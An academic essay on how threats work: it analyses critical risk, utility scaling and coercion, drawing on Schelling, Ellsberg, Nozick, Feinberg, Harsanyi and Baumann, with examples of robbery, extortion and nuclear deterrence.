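# Threats and penalties as a source of compliance: how the cost of a threat to its target is measured

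## What a threat consists of, and what decision theory says about preferences

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they do what the proposer wants. Strategists ask how a threat can prevent a war, lawyers ask whether people who gave in to a threat should be held responsible for what they did, and philosophers ask what coercion is and why it is usually wrong. All of them have to judge how serious a threat is, which requires deciding whose valuation of the harm counts.

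### The parts of a threat

The standard example of a threat is an armed robber who stops a passer-by and says "Your money or your life". The robber is the threatener and the passer-by is the target. The demand is what the target must do, or in other cases refrain from doing, to escape harm. Here the demand is to hand over the money, and the penalty is death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* splits the robber's proposal into two conditionals: if she keeps her valuables he will harm her, and if she hands them over he will not. The second conditional usually goes unspoken, but the threat depends on it, because a passer-by who expects to be killed either way has no reason to comply.

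The economist Thomas Schelling emphasised the promise implied by a threat, that the target will be spared if he complies, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). "One more step and I shoot" can deter only a listener who believes he will be safe if he stops. Schelling recalls trying the vague threat of his own anger on one of his children, until another child pointed out that he was already angry. The child could no longer avoid the penalty by behaving well.

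The penalty can fall on someone other than the target. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, Schelling retells the story that Genghis Khan drove captive women, children and old men ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted him would kill them first. The tactic works only on defenders who care about the captives.

A threat must also be credible, meaning that the target must think the threatener is likely enough to carry it out. The philosopher Henry Ian Schiller's *Is that a threat?* illustrates this with a small game. Biggs can take the last slice of pizza, which is worth 5 to him, or leave it, which is worth 0. Wedge wants the slice too, and tells him that she will punch him if he takes it. If Biggs believes her, taking the slice now leads to an outcome worth −10, so he leaves it. He still wants the slice as much as before, but Wedge has changed the consequences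 of taking it. However, punching Biggs would gain her nothing and might get her arrested, so he will believe her only if she seems to enjoy violence or to lack self-control, or if she has a reputation to maintain for future disputes.

### Warnings, force and punishment

Someone who shouts "If you try to cross the bridge it will break" also wants to change what the hearer does by pointing to a bad consequence, but this is a warning, because the bridge is weak whatever anyone says about it. On Schiller's account, a warning informs people about the game they are already playing, while a threat changes the game. If a bystander, Luke, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Biggs learns the same thing as before, but Luke is only warning him because Luke doesn't control what Wedge does.

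The line between a threat and a warning is harder to draw when the speaker controls the outcome. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" shaped most later work on the subject, considered an employer who announces that he will close the business if the workers vote for a union. A university handout on the essay, *Coercion* (2026), sets out variants of this case. The employer makes a threat if he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to swing the vote. He gives a warning if he would close anyway and tells the workers only to inform them. If he really would close but announces it to influence the vote, the handout treats the case as disputed. The workers may face the same loss in all these variants, so the size of the loss cannot be what makes something a threat, though it may determine how well the threat works.

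Direct force differs more plainly from a threat. If the robber knocked the passer-by down and took the purse, her wishes would not matter. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this physical coercion, as opposed to volitional coercion, in which the victim has to act. Some legal and political writers treat imprisonment as the central case of coercion, but most philosophers since Nozick have concentrated on threats. Schelling draws the same contrast between brute force, which has to overcome an enemy's strength, and coercion, which exploits an enemy's wants and fears. Force works even on things that have no wants, such as weeds and floods, but it cannot obtain anything that needs the victim's cooperation. This is why a police officer may use a hold that hurts until the prisoner agrees to walk. The prisoner is miserable but still chooses.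 Aquinas and Hobbes both thought that a person who acts from fear acts voluntarily, and Hobbes even held that agreements extorted by fear are valid.

If the passer-by refuses and the robber shoots her as punishment, the shot cannot make her comply. Schelling likewise observes that a hundred million Soviet deaths in retaliation would do nothing to halt a Soviet attack already under way. Reprisals can still influence later choices by making the aggression a net loss, which weakens the incentive to repeat it. Prison combines restraint with the threat of a penalty, and Schelling notes that these functions call for opposite measures of success, since restraint succeeds by the number of criminals held and the threat succeeds when few people ever have to go there.

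### Deterrence and compellence

Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrent threats, such as a minefield along a border, aim to keep the target from starting something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that aim to make the target do something, as the robber's does.

The difference affects who has to move first. A deterring side can lay its mines and wait, indefinitely if the threat works. A compelling side often has to begin the harm and keep it up until the target acts, so it must be able to bear the harm too. Compellence also needs a deadline. In 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviets that he would wait until hell froze over for an answer about their missiles in Cuba. Branislav Slantchev (2014), in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, calls this very bad strategy, because the Soviets only needed to delay until the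 missiles were operational.

Compellent demands also tend to be vaguer than deterrent ones. "Stop" is clear, but "go back" leaves the distance unspecified, and a target who retreats one mile may doubt a promise that nobody will demand another. Sometimes the penalty would destroy the thing demanded. Schelling cites a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, and the mate laughs because a dead man cannot tell them.

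Slantchev adds that a promise is costly to its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat is costly when it fails. A deterrent threat that works can therefore be vastly disproportionate to what it protects, as nuclear threats are.

### Preference and expected utility

A threat, whether it deters or compels, works by changing which option the target prefers. Decision theory is the study of how preferences, beliefs and choices fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more worth choosing. The standard theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options (completeness) and that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it will make a series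 of trades that each seem fine to them but leave them with what they started with, minus some money.

Given preferences of this kind over a finite list of options, we can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that preferred options get higher numbers. So far these utilities record only the order of the options, which is not enough to decide how to respond to a threat. The target rarely knows for certain whether the threatener will follow through, so refusal is a gamble, and to assess it the target needs some idea of how much worse one outcome is than another.

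Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get that information out of preferences alone. In the encyclopedia's example a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that will send her to Cardiff or to Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she does not care which she gets. Suppose that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Now give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. The expected utility of the ticket is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, added up:

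3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

She likes Bangkok as much as the ticket, so Bangkok also gets 3/4. If she had liked Bangkok only as much as a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would get 1/10, barely better than Amsterdam. Applying the same procedure to the outcomes of a robbery gives the target's critical risk, which is the probability of punishment for refusal at which she is indifferent between refusing and complying.

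Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this procedure is legitimate if preferences satisfy continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that, given three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

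The conditions require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but they don't specify which outcomes the agent should prefer. An agent who is indifferent between dying and losing a purse, for example, can satisfy all of them.

### Why the numbers have no natural size

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the traveller's scale was arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, and the new numbers would describe her preferences just as well. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one. In general, if *u* is a utility function for an agent, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. On both of the traveller's scales, the step from Bangkok up to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok.

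Biggs's numbers can be rescaled in the same way. Multiply them by 100 and add 1,000, and the punch is worth 0, going without pizza 1,000 and eating it 1,500. He will make the same choices as before, although none of the numbers is now negative and the gaps between them are a hundred times larger. Neither a negative number nor a large one shows that a threat is severe. The informative part is the ratio of the gaps, which is the same on both scales. For Biggs, the punch is twice as far below going without pizza as eating it is above.

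Comparisons between people are harder still. Two travellers might agree on the order of the three cities and on the 3/4, and so have identical utilities, even though the cities range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. We can't tell from their preferences which of them would suffer more in Amsterdam. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) separates the question of who is better off from the question of who would gain or lose more from a change. Answering either requires an assumption that goes beyond each person's own ranking. Harsanyi assumes that a single set of psychological laws links everyone's circumstances and personal make-up (genes, education, experience) to their utility, so that a sufficiently informed observer could put everybody on one scale.

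Harsanyi admits nobody knows these laws well, and he expects the worst mistakes about people whose background is very unlike the observer's. He still thinks philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. That seems right for two frightened robbery victims. His method becomes less reliable as the two parties grow less alike, because it depends on a psychology they share.

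### The target who does not mind

The robber's threat is enormous to almost anyone, because people much prefer losing a purse to dying. But suppose this passer-by does not mind dying and would quite like to keep her purse. The robber has the same gun and intentions, and says the same words. Would this still be a threat to her?

In *On freedom from fear*, the second-century Stoic philosopher Epictetus asks what makes a tyrant frightening, if not his guards and their swords. A small child is not afraid of them, because the child does not understand what swords are for. A man who has come to the palace hoping to die is not afraid either, and the tyrant has no power over someone who cares as little for body, property and family as children care for the shells they play with. The child might well be frightened if someone explained the swords, but the two adults already understand them and have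 no preference the tyrant can exploit. Schelling, writing about nuclear strategy, took a similar view. He held that suffering requires a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose, and that a motorist who bluffs his way through a junction would not succeed against an unmanned vehicle.

A government that relies on deterrence needs to know what its adversary values, because it may otherwise threaten things the adversary would willingly give up. A court deciding whether to enforce a contract signed under threat has to choose between considering the signer's actual fears and those of an ordinary person, which may be very different. A theory of coercion also has to classify the case of a robber who confronts a passer-by who is not afraid. He may have coerced her, he may only have tried to, or, if he could do nothing she would mind, he may not have threatened her at all.

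## When a threat makes compliance the better choice

Most people care more about dying than the passer-by who would rather keep her purse. Most targets dislike both the penalty and the demand, and they have to guess whether the threatener will follow through. Expected utility theory combines how likely they think the penalty is with how much they dislike each outcome, giving a condition for when they do better to comply.

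### The critical risk

Assume for now that a target who complies is safe. Let *a* be her utility if she refuses and the threatener does nothing, *c* her utility if she complies, and *b* her utility if she refuses and suffers the penalty. In an ordinary threat *a* is the highest of these numbers and *b* the lowest. If she puts the chance of punishment for refusal at *q*, the expected utility of refusing is

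(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

while complying gives her *c* for certain. Complying is better when *c* is the larger number, which happens when *q* × (*a* − *b*) is greater than *a* − *c*. Dividing both sides by *a* − *b* gives the condition for compliance:

*q* > *q*\* = (*a* − *c*) / (*a* − *b*)

The threshold *q*\* is the critical risk. The numerator is what she gives up by complying, and the denominator is what she stands to lose if the threatener punishes her. If the demand is trivial and the penalty severe, the critical risk is near zero, so she will comply even if she doubts the threat will be carried out. If the demand is almost as bad as the penalty, the critical risk is close to 1, and she will comply only if she is nearly sure of punishment.

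Biggs valued the pizza at 5, going without at 0 and the punch at −10, so his critical risk is 5/15, or one in three. On the other scale, where the same outcomes had the values 1,500, 1,000 and 0, it is 500/1,500, also one in three. Rescaling never changes the critical risk, because it is a ratio of two gaps on one person's scale. Wedge's utilities don't appear in the fraction, so the calculation doesn't need a unit that measures both her feelings and his.

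The economist Daniel Ellsberg used the idea of critical risk in a series of public lectures in Boston in March 1959. Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, explains it with a robbery that Ellsberg had found in a newspaper. A woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid to throw in his face and two men in the bank, and that somebody would get shot. Casselman puts the damage to the teller at 0 if he resists and she does not carry out the threat, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she carries it out. His critical risk is then 20/100, or one in five. The 0 and the 100 set the scale, so only the 20 is specific to this teller. He handed over $3,420.

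As Casselman says, nobody could measure a real teller's utilities this precisely. Ellsberg's own later work raises another difficulty. In 1961 he described what economists now call the Ellsberg paradox: many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in a pattern that no assignment of probabilities can explain. A teller who has no idea what is in the glass may not have a definite *q* to compare with his critical risk.

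### Four people and one button

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example of extortion. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that would wipe out Bob's $10,000 but cost her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Baumann assumes that Bob's utility is linear in money, so every dollar matters to him equally. The table adds three other Bobs, who have the same money but want different things.

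| What Bob is like | Keeps $10,000 (*a*) | Pays $1,000 (*c*) | Loses everything (*b*) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values every dollar equally | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Risk-averse | 2.398 | 2.303 | 0 | about 4% |
| Wants only a $10,000 ticket | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Has vowed poverty | −10,000 | −9,000 | 0 | none |

The linear Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that Alice will press the button.

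The risk-averse Bob values each extra dollar less as his wealth grows. His utility is ln(1 + *w*/1000), where *w* is his wealth in dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from $10,000 to $9,000 lowers his utility by only 0.095, whereas losing everything lowers it by 2.398. He should therefore give in if he thinks the chance that Alice means her threat is above about 4%, even if he thinks she is very probably bluffing.

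The third Bob's only use for money is to buy a ticket that costs exactly $10,000. If he pays Alice, he can't buy it, just as he couldn't if she destroyed everything he has. Even if he were certain that she would press the button, he would be indifferent between paying and refusing, and if he has any doubt he should refuse. He does mind the penalty. Alice's mistake is to demand something that would also deprive him of the one thing he wants. If she asked him to wash her car instead, he might well do it.

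The fourth Bob has vowed poverty and would be glad to lose as much money as possible. The formula gives 10% for him, as it does for the linear Bob, but here *a* − *b* is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. He will pay Alice if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is *below* 10%, because then sending her $1,000 is the better way to get rid of money. Her button is no threat to him, since the more likely he thinks she is to press it, the more reason he has to refuse.

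Alice's button, her costs and the number of dollars at stake are the same in every row, so she could not tell from them which Bob she was dealing with.

Alice can also change a target's critical risk by changing the demand. If she asks the linear Bob for $10, his critical risk falls to 0.1%, and if she asks for $9,000, it rises to 90%. Baumann measures the same thing with a different ratio, dividing what Bob loses by paying by the further amount he would lose if Alice pressed the button. For the original demand this is 1,000/9,000, or 1 to 9, which is a 10% risk expressed as odds. His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only when this ratio is below 1, which is equivalent to a critical risk below 50%.

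Giving in may cost more than the sum demanded. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann points out that a target who pays may attract other extortionists. If the linear Bob expects that paying once will lead to two more demands for $1,000, which he will also have to meet, then complying costs him $3,000 and his critical risk is 30%. This is one reason some people refuse as a matter of policy.

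### Making a costly threat believable

The critical risk is how likely punishment has to seem for Bob to comply, but Alice still has to convince him that it is that likely. Once he has refused, pressing the button would gain her nothing, as with Wedge's punch. So if Bob thinks she cares only about her money, he should put the chance of punishment at zero, and he would then refuse even if he is risk-averse.

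In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture given on 10 March 1959, Ellsberg (1968) treats this as the usual problem for people who make threats. He sets out a table in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. He also lists four ways to make a costly punishment believable.

One way to make a threat credible is to commit to it irrevocably. Schelling compares this to an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that an enemy who was counting on its retreat must reconsider. He believes that Chiang Kai-shek did something similar by moving many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been so difficult that they would have had to fight. Alice could get the same effect by connecting her button to a timer that only Bob's payment will stop.

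Another way is to put up a forfeit. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) quotes an example from Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. A buyer wants the seller of a house to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000, although the house is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then be worse off paying more, and he can prove it. Alice could likewise bet somebody $600 that she will press the button if Bob refuses. The bet costs her nothing if Bob pays, but if he refuses, backing down would cost her $600 and pressing the button only $500.

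The threatener can also keep the victim unsure whether carrying out the threat would be rational. Bob may not know whether Alice has other people to extort. If she does, she has a reputation to maintain, and pressing the button could benefit her later. Baumann mentions mafia members, who may gain respect by carrying out threats.

Ellsberg's last method is to seem irrational, or to be irrational, as he thought Hitler was. Schelling's example comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks freely past the London police. He keeps one hand on a detonator in his pocket, and the police believe he would blow up himself and them. Schelling doubts that a government can rely on this method for long if it also has to look responsible. But he adds that even a responsible government can't guarantee its own moderation, so a threat that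 would be mad to carry out may still be somewhat frightening.

The economist Reinhard Selten included this element of madness in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). A kidnapper who kills his hostage gives up the ransom, so a family that thought him perfectly rational might see no reason to pay. In Selten's model, the kidnapper may irrationally kill the hostage because the family has offered too little. The chance of this falls linearly to zero as the offer rises to the full demand, so if it is 20% when the family offers nothing, it is 10% when they offer half. The family is then buying a reduction in risk, much as the linear Bob would be, but they can choose how much to buy.

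All these methods work on the target's estimate of *q*, and they don't lower a critical risk that is too high. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) argues that this was a large part of why the United States failed to coerce North Vietnam. American threats had induced the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 without any bombing. In 1964 and 1965, threats followed by actual bombing failed to make North Vietnam, a small agricultural country, stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Ellsberg, who had taken part in both episodes and later studied them, explains that a threat works only if the risk the target perceives is greater than its critical risk. Compared with the Soviet case, he thought, North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher and its perceived risk much lower, and the United States could do very little about either.

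Ellsberg attributes the difference in critical risk to what each demand would have required the other side to give up. The Soviet leaders could withdraw the missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime or their society, and they seemed to care less about the matter than the Americans did. Many American officials assumed that the other side also had less at stake in Vietnam, and Ellsberg says flatly that they were mistaken. His evidence is suggestive at best, because he compared one success with one failure after he knew how both had turned out, and he had no measure of either government's critical risk apart from what it did. The cases also differed in other ways that he thought mattered, including American public support and a secret American concession over missiles in Turkey. Still, the amount of destruction threatened does not easily explain the different outcomes, since the United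 States actually bombed the country that held out.

### When complying may not bring safety

So far a Bob who pays has been safe. Suppose instead that Alice may press the button anyway, and let *r* be the chance of this. Paying then leaves the linear Bob with $9,000 with probability 1 − *r* and with nothing otherwise. If he thinks that she punishes refusal half the time, refusing is worth $5,000 on average, and he should pay only if

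9,000 × (1 − *r*) > 5,000

which means that *r* has to be below 4/9, or about 44%. If she punishes refusal only one time in five, refusing is worth $8,000 and *r* has to be below about 11%.

Schelling observes that governments must credibly offer amnesty or safe passage when they want rebels to surrender. Libraries and tax offices do the same to recover books and unpaid taxes. Ordinary blackmailers, he says, find such assurances troublesome when they demand that the victim do something. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models when states need threats and when they need assurances. Threats are useful in many negotiations because both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war, and a threat can get a better one. Assurances are necessary only where war would result without them.

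A nuclear standoff is the most dangerous case of this sort. The student newspaper The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* reported on the third of the 1959 lectures, in which Ellsberg argued that the Soviet Union might attack if Khrushchev came to think there was some probability of an American first strike. He published the reasoning the following year. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gives each superpower a choice between launching an all-out nuclear attack ("Strike") and doing something else ("Wait"). For the Soviet Union, *v*₁₁ is the utility of there being no all-out war, *v*₂₁ the utility of striking first, including whatever retaliation follows, and *v*₁₂ the utility of being struck first. If the Soviet leaders think that an American attack will come with probability *s* while they wait, then waiting is worth

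(1 − *s*) × *v*₁₁ + *s* × *v*₁₂

and striking is worth *v*₂₁. The two are equal when

*s*\* = (*v*₁₁ − *v*₂₁) / (*v*₁₁ − *v*₁₂)

Above this threshold the Soviets prefer to strike first. Ellsberg also calls it a critical risk, and the algebra resembles the bank teller's, but the two thresholds apply to different probabilities. The teller's threshold is for *q*, the chance of being punished if he refuses, which the robber wants him to think is high. The Soviet threshold is for *r*, the chance of being attacked even if they do what the Americans want. The United States should want this threshold to be high and the Soviet estimate of *r* to be low.

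Planners could easily miss that adding weapons can lower this threshold. Suppose that, on the Soviet scale, no war is worth 100, striking first 60 and being struck first 0. Striking first is then the better choice for the Soviet Union if it puts the chance of an American attack above 40/100, or 40%. One of Ellsberg's examples is a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A surprise Soviet attack could destroy most of them, so they would make striking first only slightly worse for the Soviet Union, say 58 instead of 60. But the Americans could use all of them if they struck first, so the value of being struck first might fall from 0 to −100. The threshold would then be 42/200, or 21%, so about half as much suspicion would make a Soviet attack look sensible. The Soviet Union would also have more grounds for suspicion, because the new missiles would make striking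 first more attractive to the Americans.

Missiles in submarines have the opposite effect, since they can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If they reduced the value of striking first to 20 and left the other values unchanged, the threshold would be 80%. The same weapons can make attack more painful for the Soviet Union, which strengthens deterrence in Ellsberg's model, and make peace more frightening, which weakens it.

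The teller knows his own preferences, but American planners had to estimate the *v*'s, and Ellsberg says they could not be certain of their estimates. Even when these implied that the Soviet leaders preferred to wait, they might be badly wrong or go out of date, or somebody might act on impulse or without authority. Ellsberg therefore wanted waiting to be better than striking by a wide margin, so that moderate errors would not matter. *Deterrence and Perception*, an article on how states misjudge one another, also says that deterrence can misfire if the two sides disagree about how much harm the threatener can do or how likely he is to do it.

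### Power as the cost of refusing

John Harsanyi used the target's costs to measure power. Other writers, such as the political scientist Robert Dahl, had measured A's power over B by how much A could change B's behaviour. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, Harsanyi (1962) argues that this leaves out what the change costs each of them. He calls the cost to B of not complying the *strength* of A's power over B, and what A has to spend to acquire or use that power its *costs*. Both are opportunity costs, meaning what each party gives up by choosing one course over another.

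Suppose one extortionist can destroy $10,000 of Bob's money and another can destroy only $1,500, both are certain to follow through, and Bob's utility is linear in money. Each demands $1,000 and gets it. They look equally powerful from Bob's behaviour, but the stronger extortionist could have asked for almost ten times as much, while the weaker one would have failed if she had asked for $1,600. Harsanyi's measure reflects this difference, as well as the difference between an extortionist who can carry out her threat for $500 and one who would have to spend her savings on it.

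The measure closely fits the condition for compliance if we take the cost of refusing to be the loss Bob can expect from punishment, *q* × (*a* − *b*). He complies when this is greater than *a* − *c*, the cost of giving in. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, writing about coercion, also compares the cost of what is threatened with the cost of what is demanded. Dividing the cost of refusing by the cost of giving in gives *q*/*q*\*, which doesn't depend on the unit. At a 50% chance of punishment, the cost of refusing is 5 times the cost of giving in for the linear Bob, more than 12 times for the risk-averse Bob, and only half for the Bob who wants the ticket.

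Alice's power over each Bob depends on what he wants. The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* defines the "bases" of A's power over B as the resources A has that serve B's goals. Control over a bank account is therefore a basis of power over the linear Bob but not over the Bob who has vowed poverty.

### Comparing the target's loss with the threatener's

Baumann measures a threat by its "threat ratio", which is the harm to the target divided by the harm to the threatener. For Alice's original threat, the ratio is 10,000/500, or 20. He suggests that extortion works well only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the threat would hurt the target more than the threatener.

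However, the two numbers are on separate scales. Baumann notes that we can rescale a person's utilities freely, and uses this to set both parties' starting points at zero. That fixes the zero of each scale but not its unit. If we count Bob's utility in cents and leave Alice's in dollars, their choices stay the same, but the ratio rises from 20 to 2,000. If we count Bob's in thousands of dollars, the ratio falls to 10/500, and the threat seems to cost Alice fifty times as much as it costs him. Changing the units doesn't affect a ratio of two gaps on one person's scale, like the critical risk, but it does change a ratio between people unless we add some assumption about how their feelings compare.

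If we measured both losses in dollars, the ratio would be 20 for every Bob in the table, including the one who would be glad if Alice pressed the button.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. If the target believes the threat, the threatener's suffering does little to make up for the target's own. Schelling mentions pedestrians who make trucks stop by walking out in front of them on busy streets, although a collision would be far worse for the pedestrian. He also says that the Soviet Union deterred the West from intervening in Hungary in 1956 because Hungary did not seem worth the risk, and that nobody had to believe a war would hurt the West more than the Soviet Union.

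Baumann's best argument for the ratio is about whether the target will believe the threat. If Alice's button destroyed all of her own money as well as Bob's, the ratio would be 1, and Baumann thinks the threat would lack credibility because it would harm Alice as much as Bob. It would certainly be hard to believe, but because Alice's loss would be large compared with her own possible gain. Baumann has a separate measure for that comparison. If Bob had a million dollars and the button destroyed all of it along with Alice's $10,000, the ratio would rise to 100, but Alice would still be ruining herself for nothing. Bob's loss would affect her decision only if she cared about it, out of spite or sympathy, and her own utilities would then already include it.

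Comparing the two losses makes more sense when the parties are haggling over the price. John Nash's theory of bargaining predicts how two people will divide a gain, given what each would get if they failed to agree. As Rausser and Swinnen (2011) explain in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Nash at first treated the results of disagreement as fixed, but in 1953 he let the parties choose their threats. Harsanyi developed a different measure of power for situations in which each side can pressure the other.

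Suppose that Alice is committed to pressing the button unless she and Bob agree on a payment. Without a deal, she ends up with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. With a deal, they have $20,000 between them, which is $10,500 more. If each of them values every dollar equally, Nash's solution splits this gain evenly, so Bob keeps $5,250 and pays Alice $4,750. The payment is half the difference between the $10,000 he would lose and the $500 she would lose, so her cost does matter here, and she would get less if pressing the button cost her more. Dollars provide the common unit, so nobody has to compare their feelings. The payment also depends on their attitudes to risk, because Nash's solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility. The risk-averse Bob would pay about $6,400 to avoid the same button press.

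## Can a threat work through any cost but the target's own?

All the Bobs faced the same button, but Alice's power over each depended on what he wanted. One could generalise from this that a threat can deter or coerce only through its cost as measured by the target's own preferences. People who accept this own-preferences claim may mean any of three things by it.

The claim that a threat works only through its cost to the target may mean that a threat cannot change what the target does unless the target minds the penalty. It may also mean that nobody can coerce a target who does not mind the penalty, or that a threat is only as serious as the target thinks the penalty is.

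Suppose the passer-by who would rather die than lose her purse refuses to hand it over, and the robber wrestles it from her. His threat did not motivate her. Philosophers disagree about whether he coerced her, and a judge would probably call a death threat serious however she felt about it. So we could accept the claim about motivation and still reject the claims about coercion and seriousness.

The claim about motivation has the simplest argument behind it:

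1. The target chooses according to her own beliefs and preferences.
2. A threat leaves the choice to her.
3. The penalty can therefore affect her choice only through how likely she thinks it is and how much she minds it.

The robber may think that death is the worst thing that can happen to anyone, but his opinion doesn't affect his target's choice unless it changes her opinion. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that a threat only attaches a penalty to an action. A threat that changed how she saw the action itself might affect her in some other way.

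### Nozick's conditions

Nozick's 1969 essay made the target's point of view part of the definition of coercion. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to this claim, P will respond to Q's doing A with a consequence that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
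4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make the consequence less likely.

Q's preferences determine whether the consequence is bad enough, Q's beliefs determine whether the threat is credible, and Q's reasons determine whether the threat explains what Q did. Nobody else has to think the consequence is bad, and P does not have to be able to carry out the threat.

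Nozick revised an earlier definition of coercion by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and the university handout on his essay goes through the cases that led him to do so. Hart and Honoré required only that the threatener's words or deeds be part of the target's reason for complying. But suppose a gunman orders a man to stand still. The man isn't afraid of bullets, but he obeys because he can see how upset the gunman would be if he moved. The threat has changed what he does, even though he isn't trying to avoid being shot. Nozick does not count this as coercion, so he requires that the target be trying to avoid the threatened consequence.

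In another of Nozick's cases, someone says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This time the consequence itself stops the other person, because there is no point in talking to someone who can't hear. Nozick still denies that this is coercion, because the talker would not have suffered by going on. He adds the condition that a threat coerces only if defying it would leave the target worse off. A threat can therefore change someone's behaviour without coercing him, even when it works through a consequence he cares about.

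Nozick's requirement for the threatener also refers to the target's preferences. A robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse to pay may hope that she refuses, yet intend to kill her if she does. If she pays, he has coerced her, although he didn't want her to comply. Nozick's full definition therefore doesn't require the threatener to want compliance. It requires of him only that he chose the penalty partly because it would make refusal seem worse to her.

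By these conditions the robber does not coerce the unafraid passer-by, because she refuses. Most philosophers of coercion agree that a threat must succeed to count as coercion, but as the encyclopedia points out, success may depend only on the target's mood that day. Grant Lamond has suggested using "coercion" for threats that succeed and "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt. Kiener explains that whether the threat must succeed may depend on why we are asking. It must have made the target act if we want to know whether to blame him for the act, but it need not have if we are interested in the threatener's methods.

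### Feinberg's measure of pressure

Nozick's conditions don't tell us how strong the pressure on a target is. Feinberg, in his book *Harm to Self* (1986), proposed a measure that he called "differential coercive pressure":

pressure = cost of the threatened consequence − cost of meeting the demand

The costs of the demand and of the threat are both measured by the target's own values. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a handout on the book, illustrates this with one scale for demands and another for threats. Demands run from pouring a cup of coffee, which costs the target 1, to betraying his comrades, which costs him 10. Threats run from withdrawing a friendship to setting off a nuclear bomb. Threatening to set off the bomb unless the target pours the coffee creates enormous pressure, while threatening to withdraw a friendship unless he betrays his comrades creates almost none. Feinberg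 speaks of "coercion proper" once the threatened consequence costs the target more than the demand does.

In the notation of the previous section, the threatened consequence costs *a* − *b* and the demand costs *a* − *c*. For the linear Bob the pressure is 10,000 − 1,000, or 9,000. For the Bob who wants only the ticket it is zero, because paying and losing everything are equally bad for him. For the Bob who has vowed poverty it is −9,000. These figures assume Alice is certain to press the button. If she might not, we multiply the cost of the threatened consequence by *q*. In an ordinary threat the pressure is then positive exactly when *q* is above the critical risk, so Feinberg's measure and expected utility theory agree about when the target should give in.

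The pressure is a difference between utilities, so its size depends on the unit we choose. We can therefore use Feinberg's scales to rank the threats one person might face, but we need more than the scales to determine which of two people is under more pressure.

Subtracting the cost of complying from the cost of the threatened penalty also hides how large both costs are. If the penalty would cost the target 10 and complying would cost him 9, the pressure to comply is 1. The pressure is the same if the costs are 2 and 1, but the first target will suffer terribly whatever he does, while the second faces only a nuisance. The two threats are equally grave if gravity means how hard a threat is to refuse, but the first is graver if it means how bad a position the target is left in. People who judge gravity by the target's own preferences still have to say which of these they mean.

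We may also call a threat grave for reasons that have little to do with the target's feelings. Feinberg notes that threatening someone with harm may be a crime even if the victim refuses to comply, and that carrying out the threat is a separate crime. A man who uses a toy pistol to demand sex may be guilty of attempted rape even though he could not have shot anyone. In such cases we are judging what the threatener was trying to do. The claim about a threat's gravity therefore seems to me the weakest of the three, unless it only means that the threat is hard to refuse.

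### When fear overrides judgement

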